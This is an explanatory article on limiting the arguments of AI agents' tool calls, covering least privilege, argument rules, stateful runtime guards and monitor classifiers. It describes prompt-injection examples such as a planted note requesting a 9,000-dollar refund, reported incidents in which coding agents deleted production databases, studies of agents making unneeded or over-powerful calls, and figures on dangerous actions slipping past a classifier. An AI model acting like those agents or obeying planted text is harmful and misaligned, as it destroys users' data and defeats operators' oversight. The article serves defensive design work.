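# Restricting the arguments of an AI agent's tool calls

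## What a tool permission grants and why it is often too broad

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that sends an email, pays a refund or queries a database. The agent's operator decides which tools it may use, and the simplest way is to allow or forbid each tool as a whole. But the harm an agent can do usually depends on the arguments, which are the values it passes to the tool, such as the email's recipient, the refund amount or the database to query. By restricting arguments, an operator can let the agent use a tool without allowing everything the tool can do.

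Such restrictions follow the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions its work requires. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that the principle is harder to apply to agents because a user typically states a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, and different routes can touch different resources. They also warn against confusing availability with authorization, since an agent may be able to use a tool in ways that the user or the organization has not allowed.

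### How an agent calls a tool

The developer first gives the model a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments and their types. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, which is a short structured message containing an identifier, the tool's name and an object with a value for each argument, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The message has no outside effect by itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The application runs the function with these arguments and sends the result back to the model, which either requests another call or finishes. For a few tools, such as web search, the model provider's servers run the code instead.

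The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools run by separate servers, follows the same pattern. The agent program asks a server for its tools, receives their names and schemas, and later sends calls with named arguments. One example in the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a weather tool whose only argument is a location, and little can go wrong whichever city the model fills in. Another tool, `execute_sql`, takes two text arguments, a region and a query. The schema allows the query to be any statement in the database language SQL, from one that reads a single row to one that deletes a table. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls, but whoever builds the server chooses the limits.

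An operator can check a tool call after the model requests it and before the function runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares each call with written rules, and gives two reasons for checking at this point. First, everything an agent does to the outside world passes through a tool call. Second, a call has a name and typed arguments, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. A program can compare an amount with 200 and get the same answer every time, but it cannot check free text that consistently.

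### A permission as a set of calls

An invented example makes the point concrete. A shop runs a support agent that answers customers and does some routine work on the shop's systems. It has five tools:

- `process_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back on an order.
- `run_query(sql)` sends a query to the shop's database.
- `export_customers(fields, filter, destination)` copies selected customer records to a file or an address.
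- `send_email(recipient, body)` sends a message.
- `apply_config(environment, change)` changes the settings of one of the shop's systems.

The clearest way to describe a permission is as the set of calls it lets through. Shi and colleagues write *A(P)* for the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. In their notation *P(c)* is the outcome of applying the policy to a call *c*. If the policy allows the call, the outcome is the call itself, unchanged; otherwise it is a fallback, such as an error message returned to the agent. Hence

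*A(P)* = { *c* : *P(c)* = *c* }.

A tool-level permission grants or refuses a whole tool. Granting `process_refund` in this way admits every combination of values:

*A(P*<sub>tool</sub>*)* = { process_refund(*o*, *a*) : *o* any order, *a* any amount }.

An argument rule adds a condition that the values in a single call must meet. If the shop caps refunds at 200 dollars, the permission becomes

*A(P*<sub>200</sub>*)* = { process_refund(*o*, *a*) : *o* any order, *a* ≤ 200 },

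which is a subset of the first set. The agent still has the tool, and it has lost only the calls above the cap.

Suppose the shop has 50,000 orders on file and the payment system accepts whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 10,000. The tool-level permission then allows 500 million distinct calls, and the 200-dollar cap reduces this to 10 million. If trusted code also fills in the order number from the customer's login, so that the model cannot choose it, 200 calls remain. These counts are only a rough guide to danger, because a single call can do all the damage. The cap lowers the worst case for one call from 10,000 dollars to 200. Fixing the order number does not lower it further, but it stops the agent from refunding somebody else's order.

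Comparing the sets of calls that two policies permit also gives an exact test for whether a change loosens a policy. Shi and colleagues call a new policy *P′* a narrowing of *P* if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that it permits no call that the old one refused. If it permits at least one such call, it is an expansion. The size of the set does not matter. Suppose the shop's agent may email three approved addresses, and someone replaces all three with a single new one. The agent can now email fewer addresses, but the change is an expansion because the old policy did not permit the new address. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions.

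### Three refunds under three permissions

Suppose the support agent proposes three refunds in one afternoon. The shop owes two of them, $40 for a broken lamp and $199 for a returned chair. The third is $9,000 on an order that cost $90.

| Proposed call | Should it run? | Tool allowed | Tool refused | Amount at most 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `process_refund("A-1017", 40)` | Yes | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
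| `process_refund("A-1033", 199)` | Yes | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| `process_refund("A-1042", 9000)` | No | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |

The shop loses 9,000 dollars if it allows the tool. If it refuses the tool, it loses nothing, but two customers wait for money they are owed and a staff member has to do the agent's work. No tool-level permission can do better, because it depends only on which tool is called, and all three calls name the same one. Only the cap on the amount lets the proper refunds through and stops the improper one.

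Commercial products already offer rules of this kind. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for writing access policies. The example policy is meant to let one named user process refunds of "$500 or less", but the condition in the code is `amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The slip is harmless, but it shows that operators have to check whether a rule allows exactly the calls they intended.

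The cap blocks some refunds the shop owes, such as one for a returned 350-dollar table, so the shop needs another way to issue large refunds. It also cannot distinguish a refund the shop owes from one it does not if both are under 200 dollars. Shi and colleagues concede a similar limit for Progent, which does not defend against an attack that stays within the privileges the task needs.

### How grants come to be too wide

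A narrower grant is plainly better here, but operators give agents whole tools partly because tools are offered as units. An MCP server may list only the tools that the caller's granted scopes permit. This filtering is useful, but it doesn't restrict the arguments the caller can pass to those tools.

Developers also adopt tools that other people built for wider purposes. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, an open community that produces security guidance, gives several cases. In one, a developer wants an agent to read documents and picks a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. In another, a tool meant for reading data logs in to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Nobody decided in either case that the agent should have the extra power, which came with the tool or the account.

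Limits can also get lost between the person who sets them and the system that should apply them. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an assistant to send one approved summary to Alice. The system records the recipient and content correctly, but then issues a credential that grants permission to send mail in general. The mail service can check that credential, find it valid and still deliver the summary to Bob. Each component works as intended, but the effective permission is much wider than the one the user gave.

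### Model error and attacks

A call that should not run can result from a model's mistake or from a deliberate attack. For example, the shop's database might store prices in cents, so that a 90-dollar order appears as 9000, and the model might pass that number to a refund tool that expects dollars. An attacker could instead use prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads and meant to make it act for the attacker. A support agent reads messages from strangers all day, and one of them could contain a line, made to look like a note from the accounts department, that calls for a refund of 9,000 dollars on order A-1042.

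Errors alone have done serious damage. In July 2026, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 5 was using Prisma, a database software package, to repair the structure of a developer's live database. It ran a command that needs a disposable "shadow" database but supplied the live database's address, and all 22 tables were deleted, according to the report listed on the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page. Prisma's blog explains that the command is designed to wipe the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, so one address in the wrong field is enough to erase a live database. Reports collected by the AI Incident Database add that the developer had given the agent write access to production. Permission to run the command covered both a harmless call and the one that erased the live database, although they differed by only one argument. Three months earlier, another coding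 agent had misread a routine task at PocketOS, a rental management platform, and deleted its production database and all the backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

Less dramatic overreach appears to be common. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with no attacker involved. A request to check a balance needs one call, for example, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. All seven models went beyond what the requests needed, by about 0.7 extra calls per request on average. They kept almost entirely to the necessary tools only when the wording was precise. The study used a strict standard, counting as necessary only what the literal words required, and some users would welcome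 some of the extra calls. It also counted tools without examining argument values. Still, it gives little reason to expect that an agent with a broad permission will use only the part it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) similarly found that agents often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure, when instructions in the prompt helped only a little.

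Attackers can do harm through ordinary tools. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a bill. Text planted elsewhere proposes a payment of the same amount, through the same tool, to a different account. A list of allowed tools cannot stop this, and neither can a cap on the amount. Only a limit on the recipient would, so an operator has to identify the dangerous argument before any rule can help.

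A limit on the right argument works against both errors and attacks. The 9,000-dollar refund call contains the same tool name and values whether the model confused cents with dollars or obeyed a planted sentence. A check on the amount depends only on those values, so it can stop the call without anyone working out why the model proposed it or detecting the planted text. OWASP similarly defines excessive agency as a weakness that permits damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Excessive agency now ranks third in the group's list of risks for applications built on language models, which OWASP (2026) revised using records of thousands of real incidents.

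Attackers affect how an operator should set the limit, because an error may produce any permitted call, but an attacker will look for the most damaging one and may repeat it. Forty-five refunds of 200 dollars total 9,000 dollars, yet each one is within the cap. To stop the series, the operator needs a runtime guard, a check that uses information beyond a single call's values, in this case a running total of refunds.

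### Queries, fields and environments

A refund amount is easy to limit because it is a number and can be given a maximum. Three of the shop's other tools need a different kind of limit, as do similar tools in most systems that give agents access to business data.

For `run_query`, whose only argument is a piece of SQL, the limit concerns the form of the query. The support agent only needs to read data, perhaps from the tables for orders and deliveries. A length limit or a list of banned words would be a poor way to define the queries it needs. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends replacing open-ended tools, where possible, with ones that do a single specific thing, such as a tool that takes an order number instead of SQL and looks up that order.

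The most important argument of `export_customers` is `fields`, which determines what customer data leaves the database. A courier needs only names and delivery addresses, but a permission that covers the whole tool also allows an export to the courier that includes dates of birth and purchase histories.

For `apply_config`, the restriction limits the environment, which is the copy of a system that a change affects. Many companies keep a staging copy for testing changes, separate from the production system that customers use. An agent allowed to try any change in staging can be very useful, but the call that makes the same change in production differs by only one word.

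## Finding the arguments that need a limit

The shop's five tools take ten arguments between them. The agent can't do much of its work if the operator limits all ten as tightly as possible, but it can still make dangerous calls if the operator limits the wrong ones. Before writing any rules, it therefore helps to list every argument of each tool, note what its value decides and name the worst value the tool would accept.

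### Taking stock of a tool

The list of arguments should come from the tool's schema and, if possible, its code. The agent's past calls are a poor guide because they may not include every argument. For example, an email tool might have an optional `cc` field that the agent leaves blank in ordinary replies but an attacker could use to copy those replies to an outside address.

Defaults matter too, because the tool uses them whenever the model omits an argument. Suppose `export_customers` exports every customer when a call has no `filter`. Omitting `filter` is then the worst case, and a rule that checks only the filters the model supplies would allow that call.

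Some arguments contain others. MCP Toolbox (2026), Google's open-source MCP server for connecting agents to databases, has an argument type called a map, which holds any number of named values. By default, these can mix text, numbers and true-or-false settings, according to its documentation on tools. A developer can require all the values to have one type, but that does not restrict the names. If the shop's `change` argument is a map, one call might alter the colour of a banner and another might switch off the fraud checks, so the inventory needs a line for each setting the tool can change.

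Asking what a value decides can reveal effects that aren't obvious. For example, Google's BigQuery, a service for analysing large datasets, offers agents an `execute_sql` tool with a `project_id` argument. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* explains that this argument determines which project pays for the query.

An argument's worst value is the most harmful one the tool would accept, however unlikely the agent is to choose it. If an inventory made before the Prisma accident had listed the live database as the worst value for the shadow-database address, it would have shown that this argument needed a limit.

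### Six roles for arguments

Arguments that decide similar things tend to need similar limits. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) sort arguments into six roles in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. They devised the roles for PACT, a monitor that checks whether each value came from a source suited to the argument's role, but the roles are also useful for choosing fixed limits.

- A target is a destination, such as a recipient, a web address or an account.
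- A command is something the tool executes, such as a shell command or a query that changes data.
- A credential is a secret, such as a password.
- Content is the material an action carries, such as the body of an email.
- A selector picks out an object, often by an ID or a filter.
- A control changes how the tool behaves. One example is `dry_run`, a common setting that makes a tool simulate an action without carrying it out.

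Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing arguments because they determine where an action takes effect, what the tool executes or whose access it uses. An outside web page may supply the text of a summary, but it should not determine who receives the summary.

| Tool | Argument | What the value decides | Role | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `process_refund` | `order_id` | Which order, and so who gets the money | Selector, but works as a target | An attacker's order |
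| | `amount` | How much the shop pays | No close fit | 10,000 dollars |
| `run_query` | `sql` | What the database does | Command | A statement that deletes the customer table |
| `export_customers` | `fields` | Which facts about each customer leave | Selector | Every field |
| | `filter` | Which customers the export covers | Selector | Blank, which matches everyone |
| | `destination` | Who receives the file | Target | An outsider's address |
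| `send_email` | `recipient` | Who receives the message | Target | An outsider's address |
| | `body` | What the message says | Content | Another customer's personal data |
| `apply_config` | `environment` | Which copy of the system changes | Target | Production |
| | `change` | Which setting changes, and to what | Command | Switching off the fraud checks |

None of the ten is a credential. The tools' own code should hold any passwords they need, so that the model never handles them.

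Two of the entries don't fit neatly into a single role. An order number normally only identifies a record, but a refund goes to whoever paid for the order, so here the number also determines who receives the money. The amount is clearly dangerous, yet none of the six roles describes it well. An operator who looked only for targets, commands and credentials would miss the amount, which is a good reason to write down each argument's worst value as well as its role.

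### The same name in different tools

An argument with the same name can have different roles in different tools. In a web search tool, `query` is ordinary content, and a bad value will usually just return useless results, but in a database tool it can be a command that deletes records. A `path` is a target in a tool that writes files but may be harmless text elsewhere. Fan and colleagues therefore assign roles separately for each tool and, in doubtful cases, refuse queries that would change data.

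The role of `filter` can depend on code that the schema doesn't show. If the export tool has a single text argument, `filter`, and uses it to look for customers who live in a given city, `filter` is a selector. A tool with the same schema could instead paste the text into an SQL statement, which makes `filter` a command, because a carefully written value can change what the statement does.

MCP Toolbox makes this difference explicit. An ordinary parameter fills a marked place in an SQL statement the developer has already written, and the database treats it as a value. A template parameter becomes part of the statement's text before the database prepares it. Template parameters are useful for choosing columns or tables, but the documentation warns that they are open to SQL injection, in which a value adds its own SQL to the statement, and recommends restricting them to a list of allowed values.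 The shop's `fields` argument, which lists column names, may well be a template parameter. If so, it could act as a command unless the developer restricts it to allowed columns.

### Having software assign the labels

An operator with five tools can fill in the inventory by hand, but one with hundreds will want software to draft it. Fan and colleagues wrote rules that draft roles from each tool's name, argument names, types and descriptions. For example, the rules label an argument called `recipient` as a target and one called `api_key` as a credential. Unclear arguments get a cautious label. On 20 real MCP tools, this automatic method assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments. At that rate, if errors were independent, the method would have about a one-in-four chance of getting all ten of the shop's arguments right.

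ToolFence, the system Li and colleagues built to stop payments to the wrong account, uses a language model to find the arguments that need a limit. The model reads the tools' descriptions and schemas and is told not to judge risk from words in the names. It produces a manifest that gives each tool an effect label, such as READ, COMMUNICATION, FINANCIAL or DELETE, and marks each argument as sensitive or not. In the paper's payment example, both the recipient and the amount are marked sensitive, so this simpler yes-or-no flag catches the argument that the six roles handle badly.

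Effect labels help an operator decide which tools to examine first, and ToolFence also uses them to set its checks. For example, it limits how often an agent may make most kinds of call but exempts reads. The shop would therefore need to label `export_customers` carefully, because it reads from the database but also sends the result elsewhere. `run_query` has no single correct label because its effect depends on the SQL.

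ToolFence keeps the manifest separate from the tool catalogue that the agent sees, since the catalogue can contain descriptions written by third parties, who could disguise a payment tool as a harmless lookup. When Li and colleagues switched off the checks on arguments flagged as sensitive in one test, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Under attack, the agent completed 44.3% of its tasks with the checks and 45.0% without them, so the checks had little effect on task completion.

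To measure the effect of wrong roles, Fan and colleagues mislabelled arguments on purpose. Labelling every target as content cut PACT's security score from 100% to 40%, because untrusted text could then determine the recipients. When they labelled all content as targets, security stayed at 100% but utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, fell to 40%. Random mistakes did far less damage, and both scores stayed above 90% with a fifth of the labels wrong and some backup rules in place.

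Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, though, because a method that misreads `query` in one tool will probably misread it in others. A person should check the draft, starting with the arguments labelled as content. If the software wrongly labels an email's recipient as content, nobody may notice until an attack succeeds, whereas if it wrongly labels the body as a target, staff will soon notice that ordinary replies no longer go out. The work need not take long. In a week-long trial of PACT, setup took 75 minutes for 15 tools.

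### Four ways to treat an argument

After finishing the inventory, the operator can remove an argument, bind it in trusted code, limit its values or leave it open. It makes sense to consider these options in that order, because removing or binding an argument takes the choice away from the model altogether.

An argument that never needs to vary can be removed. If the agent only tests changes in staging, the shop can replace `apply_config(environment, change)` with `apply_staging_change(change)`, so the model can't pass "production" as the environment. A tool for full refunds could likewise look up what the customer paid instead of taking an amount. But the shop would still need the amount argument for partial refunds, such as ten dollars off a scratched table.

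Binding suits a value that varies from call to call but that the shop's own systems already have, such as the customer's ID. It also suits the customer's email address if the agent only emails the person it is helping.

The model has to supply some values because choosing them is part of its job, but the operator can limit the choice. MCP Toolbox lets developers set a minimum and maximum for numbers and list allowed or excluded values. The 200-dollar refund cap and a list of permitted columns for `fields` are both limits of this kind. Setting a limit takes more thought than removing or binding an argument, because the operator has to predict which values legitimate tasks will need.

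The shop should leave `body` open because no fixed list of replies would cover everything customers ask about. Open text can still do harm, and Fan and colleagues say that PACT does not stop harmful material in a permitted content field. But a limit on one argument can make another less dangerous. If `recipient` is bound to the customer's own address, an attacker can no longer use the email tool to send that customer's data to an outsider. The agent could still make a false promise or include somebody else's details, and those risks need a different kind of check.

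### Binding a customer's ID to the login

Suppose the shop adds a `list_orders(customer_id)` tool. If the model fills in the ID, a customer could type "I am customer 5512" and see a stranger's orders. The shop can prevent this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

When the customer signs in, the login service issues a token, a digitally signed record of who they are. The token's `sub` entry holds the user's ID. The agent program sends the token to the tool server in a request header, separately from the arguments the model writes. The server checks the token's signature, expiry date and intended audience, as MCP Toolbox's *Generic OIDC Auth* describes. It then copies the ID into the argument and runs a fixed query for that customer's rows. The customer can still type any number into the chat, but the tool no longer accepts an ID from the model.

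Google calls this an authenticated parameter. MCP Toolbox's *AuthServices* distinguishes it from an authorized invocation, in which the server checks the token before allowing the call. That check alone would not protect the shop, because a customer with a valid login could still request someone else's orders. Systems that serve several companies may need to bind a second value. In an example from Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, the token supplies both the user's ID and the ID of the tenant, the organization whose data the user may see.

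Values that do not come from a login can also be bound. With the method in MCP Toolbox's *Core*, the agent program sets an argument before it gives the tool to the model, and the model cannot change it. The value can be a constant or the result of a function that runs at each call. This requires no change to the server, so another program connected to the same server could still set a different value.

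A server can do the binding itself. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies*, a bookshop tool needs a title and the number of copies in stock. The model supplies the title, and the server's own function looks up the stock. The schema shows only the title, and the server ignores any stock figure that a client sends, so the model cannot get that figure wrong. The guide recommends this method for prices, identities and permissions, but warns against reading a user's identity from an ordinary request header, because the client can write anything there. A login token also travels in a header, but its signature lets the server detect a forgery.

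A login identifies the customer but doesn't determine which order to refund. If the customer has placed only one order, the shop's code can fill in `order_id` too. Otherwise the agent has to choose the order, and the tool should accept only orders that belong to the bound customer. Binding to a login works only when the customer is the one logged in. If a staff member uses the agent on a customer's behalf, the token contains the staff member's ID, so the shop has to identify the customer some other way.

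### Replacing one broad tool with several narrow ones

Binding the ID in `list_orders` achieves little if the agent can still ask for any customer's orders through `run_query`. The `sql` argument holds a whole program, so one value can determine which tables the database reads, which customers' rows it returns and whether it changes anything. The operator cannot limit these separately without analysing the SQL. Shell commands pose the same problem.

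Where the work permits, replacing such a tool with several narrow ones is easier. MCP Toolbox offers ready-made tools such as `execute_sql` for developers exploring a database, and recommends custom tools for agents in production. In its hotel example, the developer writes the SQL that searches for hotels by name, and the model supplies only the name.

The shop could replace `run_query` with three tools:

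- `list_orders()` returns the customer's orders.
- `get_order(order_id)` returns the items and prices in one order.
- `get_delivery(order_id)` returns the delivery date and status.

Each would run a fixed query that reads only the logged-in customer's records, with the customer's ID bound and absent from the schema. The model would choose only an order number, and all three tools would clearly count as READ. The shop must also remove `run_query`, because *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that agents tend to choose the stronger tool.

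Narrow tools make the agent less flexible. If a manufacturer recalls a faulty battery and a customer asks which of their orders contained one, the agent could have answered with a single SQL query. With the three narrow tools, it must look through every order, and it cannot answer at all if the battery's batch number is in a table that none of the tools reads. A staff member can handle the question, and the shop can add a tool if customers keep asking. But somebody has to write and maintain each new tool, and the model is more likely to pick the wrong one from a long list of similar tools.

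Splitting a broad tool into narrow ones suits a support agent, because customers tend to ask the same things, much better than it suits a data analyst's agent, because the analyst's job is to ask new questions. A coding agent could have `run_tests()` and `format_code()` in place of an open shell, but it would get stuck when it had to investigate an unfamiliar error. In these cases the operator may have to keep the broad argument and restrict what the program inside it can do.

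## Deciding between an argument rule and a runtime guard

Suppose the shop wants to cap each refund at 200 dollars and each customer's total refunds at 1,000 dollars a day. An argument rule is enough for the first limit, but the second depends on earlier refunds and so needs a runtime guard. An operator should work out which of the two each limit needs before writing any of them, because a guard takes more work to build and can go wrong in ways that a rule cannot.

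### What information the check needs

An argument rule uses only the tool's name, the values in one call and fixed facts such as the user's role. "Only a supervisor may change production" is an argument rule because checking it requires only the value of `environment` and the user's role. A runtime guard also uses other information, such as the agent's earlier calls, the meaning of a piece of text, or a judgement from a person or another model.

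Argument rules and runtime guards both run at the time of the call, so the word "runtime" doesn't distinguish them. Fan and colleagues call PACT a "runtime monitor", and Li and colleagues discuss ToolFence alongside other runtime guards, although both systems mainly check arguments. Both also check where each value came from, a borderline case because the call itself doesn't contain that information. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction between checks on a proposed call's arguments and checks on the history of calls. One of their examples of the second kind is VIGIL, which checks the order of events and how values pass from one call to another.

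A check that uses a database lookup can depend on the agent's earlier calls without this being obvious. If a refund may not exceed the price the customer paid, the check can look up that price and still be an argument rule, because the price stays the same. If a refund may not exceed the amount still unrefunded on the order, the code might be almost identical, but the limit changes whenever the agent pays a refund. This second check is a runtime guard whose state is stored in the order record. A simple test is whether the agent's own calls could change the result of an identical call made later.

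### Ten refunds of 199 dollars

A customer who has placed ten orders, each for a 199-dollar chair, could persuade the agent to refund all ten in one afternoon. Each call would be within the 200-dollar cap, but the shop would pay out 1,990 dollars. Lowering the cap would mostly hurt customers with honest claims, because an attacker could make up the difference with more calls.

To enforce the daily limit, the shop needs to track *S*, the total already refunded to this customer today. The guard allows a refund of *a* dollars only if *a* ≤ 200 and *S* + *a* ≤ 1,000, and each refund paid adds *a* to *S*.

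| Proposed refund | Total before | Total if paid | Cap per refund | Cap per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $199 | $0 | $199 | Allows | Allows |
| Fifth, $199 | $796 | $995 | Allows | Allows |
| Sixth, $199 | $995 | $1,194 | Allows | Refuses |
| A smaller one, $5 | $995 | $1,000 | Allows | Allows |

The fifth and sixth refunds are for the same amount, yet the guard allows one and refuses the other. Only the history differs.

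The counter can fail if the agent makes several calls at once. Suppose two 199-dollar refunds arrive together when the total is 796 dollars. If the program checks both before updating the total, each appears to bring it to 995 dollars, so both go through and the customer has 1,194 dollars. A lock prevents this by making each call wait until the previous one has finished reading and updating the total. *Token Budgets* (2026) tested this kind of error on spending limits for agents and reports that a counter without a lock exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while a counter with a lock never did.

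The shop must also decide when a refund counts. If the guard waits until the payment succeeds, it can let other calls through in the meantime. It is safer to reserve the amount before the call, then confirm the reservation if the payment succeeds or release it if the payment fails. Timeouts are harder to handle because the payment may have gone through without a reply, and a retry can then repeat it, as Zhou and Zhang point out. The guard should keep the money reserved until someone establishes what happened. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar precaution in a system that follows a task from the user's request to its completion. Each authorization is valid for one use, and the system compares the tool's result with the authorized call before recording that step as done.

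Finally, the counter has to total refunds across the right set of calls. If it counts per chat session, a customer can reset it by opening a new chat. If it counts per customer account, someone with twenty accounts can still collect 20,000 dollars a day. A shop-wide limit would stop that, but an attacker could then use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting for refunds. The shop may want both a per-account limit and a shop-wide one, with the shop-wide limit set well above an ordinary day's refunds.

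### Rules and guards as automata

Computer security had an exact account of this difference long before language-model agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program's steps one at a time and stop it before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor can be described as an automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between states as it reads a sequence of inputs. It has four parts:

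- a set of states *Q*;
- a set of starting states *Q*<sub>0</sub>, drawn from *Q*;
- a set of possible inputs *I*, which here are tool calls;
- a transition function *δ*, which gives the states the monitor may enter next.

If *δ* gives no next state for a call, the monitor refuses it.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". The program may do anything in the first state, but reading a file moves the monitor to the second, where the program may do anything except send messages. The shop could use the same design to stop the agent from emailing outsiders once it has exported customer data.

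An argument rule is the case with only one state. Call the state *q*, and let *R* be the set of calls the rule allows. Then

*δ*(*q*, *c*) = {*q*} if *c* is in *R*, and *δ*(*q*, *c*) = ∅ otherwise.

The monitor is always in the same state, so earlier calls can't affect whether it allows a new one. An argument rule therefore can't enforce a daily cap unless it refuses every refund. If it allows a refund of *a* dollars once, it also allows it *n* times, for a total of *na* dollars, which exceeds any daily cap *D* once *n* is greater than *D*/*a*. The shop's counter can enforce the cap because it has many states. In whole dollars it needs 1,001, one for each total from 0 to 1,000, although in practice a program just stores the number.

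Even with memory, a monitor can only block steps and can't make the agent take one. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver after a customer has paid, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. The monitor must also recognise every way of performing the step it guards against. If the shop's guard watches for `export_customers` but the agent reads the same records through `run_query`, the ban on emailing outsiders never takes effect.

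### Trident's policies with memory

*Trident* (2026) applies Schneider's automata to agents. The states of a Trident policy record how far a task has progressed, and its registers save values from earlier calls. In the paper's main example, a manager called Jane forwards a caterer's invoice, and a user asks the agent to deal with it. The policy lets the agent read Jane's email and saves the sender's address in a register. The agent may reply only after that, and only to that address. A separate rule allows one successful payment of at most 5,000 dollars to a vendor on file. A second payment needs the user's approval, even if its recipient and amount are acceptable.

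Trident's registers still couldn't hold the shop's running total. A register can receive a value only once per task, and a policy can test only whether that value equals another or appears in a list. The shop could instead allow five refunds of at most 200 dollars each, which also limits the total to 1,000 dollars. But this would block the sixth refund for a customer with six broken 20-dollar lamps, who is owed only 120 dollars. The restrictions on registers and tests let a program prove, before the task starts, that one policy allows nothing another forbids.

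Memory also complicates the test for whether a policy change gives the agent more power. Suppose the shop raises the limit from five refunds to ten. The agent can now pay out twice as much, but Progent would treat the change as a narrowing because it compares sets of individual calls, and the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Trident would detect the difference because it also compares the sequences of calls that each policy allows.

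Policies that can depend on earlier calls are still uncommon. Of the ten earlier defences in Trident's comparison, only AgentSpec and FORGE have them. The comparison leaves out ToolFence and TraceGrant, which both limit how many calls an agent may make.

### Sorting the shop's requirements

It helps to write each requirement as a plain sentence and then ask what a check would need in order to enforce it.

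| Requirement | Kind of check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds 200 dollars | Argument rule | `amount` |
| Only supervisors change production | Argument rule | `environment` and the user's role |
| Exports contain only names and delivery addresses | Argument rule | `fields` |
| No customer receives more than 1,000 dollars a day | Guard with memory | Earlier refunds |
| The agent sends no email to outsiders after an export | Guard with memory | Earlier exports |
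| Emails contain no false promises or other customers' details | Guard with judgement | The meaning of `body` |
| The agent refunds only customers who ask for a refund | Guard with judgement | The conversation |
| The agent refunds only goods that are really damaged | Neither | The state of the goods |
| Every customer who is owed a refund gets one | Neither | A way to make the agent act |

The requirement about emails concerns harmful text in a permitted field, such as a promise of a refund that the shop doesn't owe. A list of banned phrases might catch "we guarantee a full refund", but the model can word the same promise in many other ways. The check therefore has to judge what the text means, and it will sometimes be wrong.

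A call can also be harmful even when every value in it is permitted. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent refunds 150 dollars on that customer's own order. The order number is valid, the amount is below the cap and the daily total is low. Fan and colleagues say PACT's guarantee doesn't cover a similar case, in which the model calls a dangerous tool using only values from trusted sources. Trident failed this way once in 909 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-120b in AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents. The attack asked the agent to visit a web page, which the policy allowed for any task.

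The conversation can show that the customer never asked for a refund, but not whether the lamp is really broken. The shop would need to see a photograph or inspect the lamp, so that requirement belongs under "neither". No check on the agent's calls can enforce the last requirement because, as Schneider explains, a monitor can only refuse. A daily list of unanswered claims would help those customers more than any such check.

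Operators can sometimes replace a judgement with a stricter rule. If the agent can only choose from ten approved messages and fill in the order number and delivery date, it can't make up a promise. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but blocks acceptable behaviour too. A fixed set of messages might suit a shop whose customers mostly ask about deliveries, but it would make the agent much less useful for resolving complaints.

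### Weighing rules against judgement

Fixed rules are predictable, and an auditor can read one afterwards to see why a call went through. But whoever writes a rule has to anticipate what the agent will need to do. Li and colleagues note that fixed rules can leave out a step the task needs or allow a tool too broadly.

A guard with memory keeps most of these advantages, since the same call after the same history gets the same answer. It can also be fast. In Trident's tests on tasks where the agent had to act on untrusted documents, the policy checks and the tools together took less than 6% of the running time. Language model calls took nearly all the rest, and they raised the cost of a run to between 10 and 24 cents, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an agent without a defence.

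Judgement involves a harder trade-off, and the best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. In its "auto mode", a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. This mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. Before auto mode, users had to approve most such actions themselves, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried that people had stopped paying close attention.

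The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

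The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also comes from a version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. The misses are still informative because, in most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A support agent's guard could easily make the same mistake with a customer who says "please sort this out".

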